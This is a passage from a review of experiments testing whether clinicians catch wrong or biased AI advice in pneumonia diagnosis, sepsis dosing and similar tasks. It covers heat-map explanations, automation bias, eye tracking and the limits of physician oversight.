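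Some of the AI predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the team had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these maps could highlight irrelevant features such as the low bone density of older patients.

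| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points of accuracy lost. The 95% interval for their effect runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped somewhat, or the difference could have been chance. Even with heat maps, accuracy was between 4.9 and 13.2 points lower than without AI.

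To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that it highlights bone, know that bone doesn't show whether a patient has pneumonia, and conclude that the model is probably responding to age. This is much harder than checking a marked area of a brain scan for blood.

Other diagnostic software has a similar effect on clinicians. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. Their confidence was not related to whether the software was right.

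### Dangerous doses on a simulated ward

Researchers at Imperial College London, including the AI Clinician's lead developer, ran the test closest to real sepsis treatment. They put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated unit with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart, and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked. Because both articles describe the same experiment, their results don't independently confirm each other.

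Each physician saw six patients. They examined each patient, chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. The AI's recommendation appeared on a large screen only after these steps. The physician could then revise the doses, and finally said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. The team explained the difference between disagreeing with a dose and thinking it dangerous enough to stop.

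The six recommendations were invented. Four were safe and two were unsafe, meaning that they called for far too much or far too little fluid, vasopressor or both. One unsafe recommendation was to increase vasopressor dramatically for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The team had other doctors rate the cases beforehand, and 93% of the ratings agreed on which recommendations were safe.

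Every recommendation came with four explanations, all of kinds that developers use for real policies:

- a sentence on how much higher the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the software predicted if the doses changed
- the five inputs that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past patients who had most influenced the software's training.

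Physicians distinguished quite well between safe and unsafe advice:

| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Wanted a senior or second opinion after seeing it | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid rate | 80 ml per hour | 40 ml per hour |
| Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

According to the article's summary, 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this figure includes physicians who would have let the recommendation go ahead and had asked a senior colleague for a second opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior colleague would usually have stopped it, which is reasonable on a well-staffed unit but less so at night. If only the physicians' own decisions are counted, about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

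Physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters because most advice from a usable system should be safe. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At these rates, physicians would stop about 42 of the 50 unsafe recommendations and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of those they stopped would be safe. If the safe recommendations they stopped were better than the physicians' own choices, the hospital would lose much of the software's benefit.

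Physicians also shifted their doses about as far towards unsafe advice as towards safe advice, as measured by the weight on advice. A doctor can therefore refuse a dangerous dose and still prescribe more than originally planned. An average change of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute amounts to 6.4 micrograms a minute for an 80 kg patient. The physicians who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

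In one of the two unsafe cases, after each physician had decided whether to stop the recommendation, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior doctors, gave way and accepted a dose they had meant to stop.

### Where did the physicians look?

Eye-tracking glasses recorded the physicians' fixations, the points where their eyes came to rest. Physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Physicians didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

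The clinicians seem to have recognised the dangerous doses without investigating the software's reasons. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, so comparing it with the software's may have been enough.

This is weak evidence against explanations in general. With 19 physicians, the study was too small to rule out a moderate increase in attention. The explanations for a given patient were identical for safe and unsafe doses, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed whether the dose was safe. Every physician saw all four explanations, so the study could not measure how many unsafe doses they would have stopped without an explanation.

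Physicians rated the explanations as a whole 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their rating of each one didn't correlate with how much they looked at it. They gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to the explanation that showed three past patients, yet they looked at it more than any other, relative to its size on the screen. It contained a lot of text, so they may have needed longer to read it.

### Imperfect advice on six hard cases

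The Imperial team made its unsafe doses extreme on purpose. A real policy is more likely to recommend a plausible but second-best treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using the software behind the eight reasoning cues. The software ranks treatments by the death rate among similar past patients.

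They first scored the software on 6,928 past patients using weighted importance sampling. Overall, it scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose plausible treatments differed widely, the cases where a doctor might most want help, it scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors (−4.21 to 1.83). That result alone could be chance, but the drop in its advantage compared with other patients was significant.

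The team then recruited 228 American critical-care physicians and gave each four to six complex cases from a set of six. For each patient, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, had rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). Each patient had one to four plans with the top rating, and these counted as optimal.

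Each physician made one decision without AI. For the others, the team randomly assigned physicians to one of three types of advice:

- **Recommended Treatment:** the plan with the lowest estimated mortality.
- **Options to Consider:** the two or three plans with the lowest estimated mortality.
- **Options to Avoid:** the one to three plans with the highest estimated mortality.

The two lists gave physicians less protection from bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected them to give more, because a list leaves more of the reasoning to the doctor.

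| Advice | Chose an optimal plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and significantly better than those told what to avoid (p = 0.002). But no type of advice significantly improved on working unaided, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). The experiment therefore shows that physicians can resist a good deal of poor advice, but only suggests that they may benefit from such advice.

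Poor advice may have led to good decisions by steering physicians towards plans close to the recommended one. The treatment plans form a grid, with fluids and diuretics along one side and vasopressors along the other. If the software recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, neighbouring plans include up to a litre with no vasopressor, and more than a litre with one vasopressor. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians on the same cases (p = 0.09). In those cases, neighbouring plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than unaided physicians did.

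Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the patient and then move partway towards the advice. One participant said it felt as though someone was watching and judging the decision. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the advice made them think harder, though five of those seven had received a single recommendation.

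The benefit also depends on how close the poor recommendations were to good plans. There were only six patients, and the poor recommendations may often have been one step away from an optimal plan, in which case moving towards the advice would improve a decision. If the software had recommended fluid for a patient who needed diuretics, moving even part of the way towards its advice would have been a mistake.

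Physicians also showed automation bias. They chose exactly the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was no smaller when the recommendation was poor. The bias was worse with the lists. Options to Consider raised how often physicians chose the listed plans from 15.6% to 38.5%, again regardless of the plans' quality. When Options to Avoid wrongly included good plans, physicians chose those plans 4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%.

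Some physicians found it frustrating to see opposing options with similar estimates, and 23 wanted to know what to do rather than what to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues suspect that the lists distracted physicians from the patient. If so, explanations could distract clinicians too, but the experiment compared only amounts of advice, not explanations.

### Can physicians learn from outcomes that the software is wrong?

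A doctor who misses an error might still notice over several months that the software's advice doesn't match what happens to patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

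The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients | Correct rating |
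|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians believed the labels in both experiments, and in the second they also thought an ineffective drug worked. Only the first experiment included questions about their general attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither made a significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

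Following the labels also left physicians without evidence they needed. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients would do without the drug. Developers face the same problem with hospital records. But a lack of untreated patients can't explain the physicians' mistake about the useless drug in "low sensitivity" patients. The average physician treated 11 of these patients, of whom about eight recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered, so the recovery rates were similar.

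Some physicians may have misread the question and reported how often treated patients recovered, ignoring untreated patients. The average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were 69.5 and 67.6, close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. That reading would explain the high ratings, but not the gap between the two groups, whose treated patients recovered equally often.

The experiments left out most of the information doctors normally have. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no test results, and weren't told whether the AI system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting it under those conditions may have been sensible at first. It became less sensible as the outcomes accumulated. The physicians received no explanations, so the experiments can't show whether one would have helped.

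### Reliability on similar cases

Software could show how often its advice has been right in similar cases instead of explaining the advice. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this on 272 members of the public, who had to guess whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked without AI. The other four saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time. Of these, one saw only the predictions, one also saw the model's overall accuracy, one its confidence in each prediction, and one its accuracy both overall and for similar people.

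To produce the last of these, the team trained a decision tree to predict where the model would be right or wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the model's accuracy within the person's group. If the model had been right for 110 of 200 similar people, the user would see 55% next to the model's overall accuracy of 80%. The tree wasn't especially good at distinguishing the model's right predictions from its wrong ones, with an accuracy of 66%.

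*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), the team's later article for doctors, says that stating accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but stating overall accuracy did not. The 2025 article said that any information about performance improved decisions. Both articles favour accuracy on similar cases, although the earlier one describes its advantage over confidence scores as slight. The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better.

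Gurney and colleagues say that the display was especially valuable when the model was confidently wrong, but the study's design makes this hard to explain. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were either both above 80% or both below it. The display was therefore also misleading when the model was confidently wrong. It may have made people more cautious in general, but only four of the 40 cases were of this kind and each group had around 50 people, so the result needs repeating, preferably with clinicians.

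Developers can't calculate how often a sepsis policy was right for similar patients because, unlike a person's income, the right dose isn't known even afterwards. They could instead show how an expert panel rated the policy's advice in such cases, or warn doctors about groups of patients in which its estimated advantage disappears. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging complex cases, and their scores for different groups of patients show how a developer might identify them. Those scores still come from past records, so they have all the weaknesses of off-policy evaluation.

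### Which errors do clinicians catch?

Physicians in the Imperial experiment stopped most of the dangerous doses, but clinicians in the other experiments often followed wrong advice. One likely reason is that the errors at Imperial were larger. Any intensive-care doctor would notice an extreme vasopressor dose, whereas a second-best antidepressant doesn't look wrong.

When the advice appears may also matter. The Imperial physicians had to commit to a dose before they saw the software's. In the antidepressant and respiratory failure studies, the advice arrived with the case, and Vinas and colleagues' physicians saw the label before making each decision. A doctor who has already written down 0.1 will notice a recommendation of 0.5, while one who has not yet decided may take 0.5 as a starting point. But these experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference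 mattered. Researchers could find out by showing physicians the same unsafe doses before or after they choose their own, and by varying how far those doses are from safe ones.

Explanations made little difference in either setting. Physicians apparently didn't need one to catch an obvious error. For a subtle error, an explanation could help only if it contained a clue that the clinician noticed and understood. The antidepressant explanations mostly lacked such a clue, and clinicians seem to have missed or misunderstood the clues in the heat maps. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. AI predictions raised people's accuracy on visual puzzles from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding explanations, heat maps or probabilities produced no detectable further gain. In every version, people were much better at agreeing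 with correct predictions than at recovering from wrong ones.

Explanations might better help clinicians reject wrong advice if they compared the recommended dose with the alternatives and changed when the advice was unsafe. No one has tested this with clinicians treating sepsis.

### The clinician as the last safeguard

American and European rules rely on clinicians to review advice and override it when necessary. Based on the Imperial figures, a physician working alone would miss about one in six dangerous doses, even after an unhurried examination with a researcher in the room, in a setting less busy than a real ward.

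Errors were also unusually common in these experiments. A third of the recommendations were wrong in the antidepressant and Imperial studies, and half of the predictions in the respiratory failure study came from a biased model. If a hospital's software gave one dangerous recommendation in 500, doctors would see hundreds of sound ones between errors and would probably check each one less carefully. In the mammography study, ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to establish trust.

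A hospital can reduce the number of errors that reach the doctor. If fixed limits in the software blocked 90 of every 100 dangerous doses, and physicians stopped 83% of the other ten, fewer than two would reach patients, instead of 17 with physicians alone. The real number would be higher, because the doses that pass a fixed limit are likely to be less obvious and so harder for physicians to catch. Only the doctor at the bedside can catch some of these, such as an ordinary fluid rate for a patient who is visibly overloaded with fluid. This is a good reason to have doctors examine the patient and choose a dose before the software shows its own.

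Hospitals also can't expect doctors to discover a faulty policy from their own patients' outcomes. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study didn't, even with immediate, unambiguous results from 60 patients. In intensive care, an outcome may take weeks to appear and depend on dozens of other decisions. Someone at the hospital has to compare outcomes across many patients, including those whose doctors rejected the advice, and have the authority to switch the software off.
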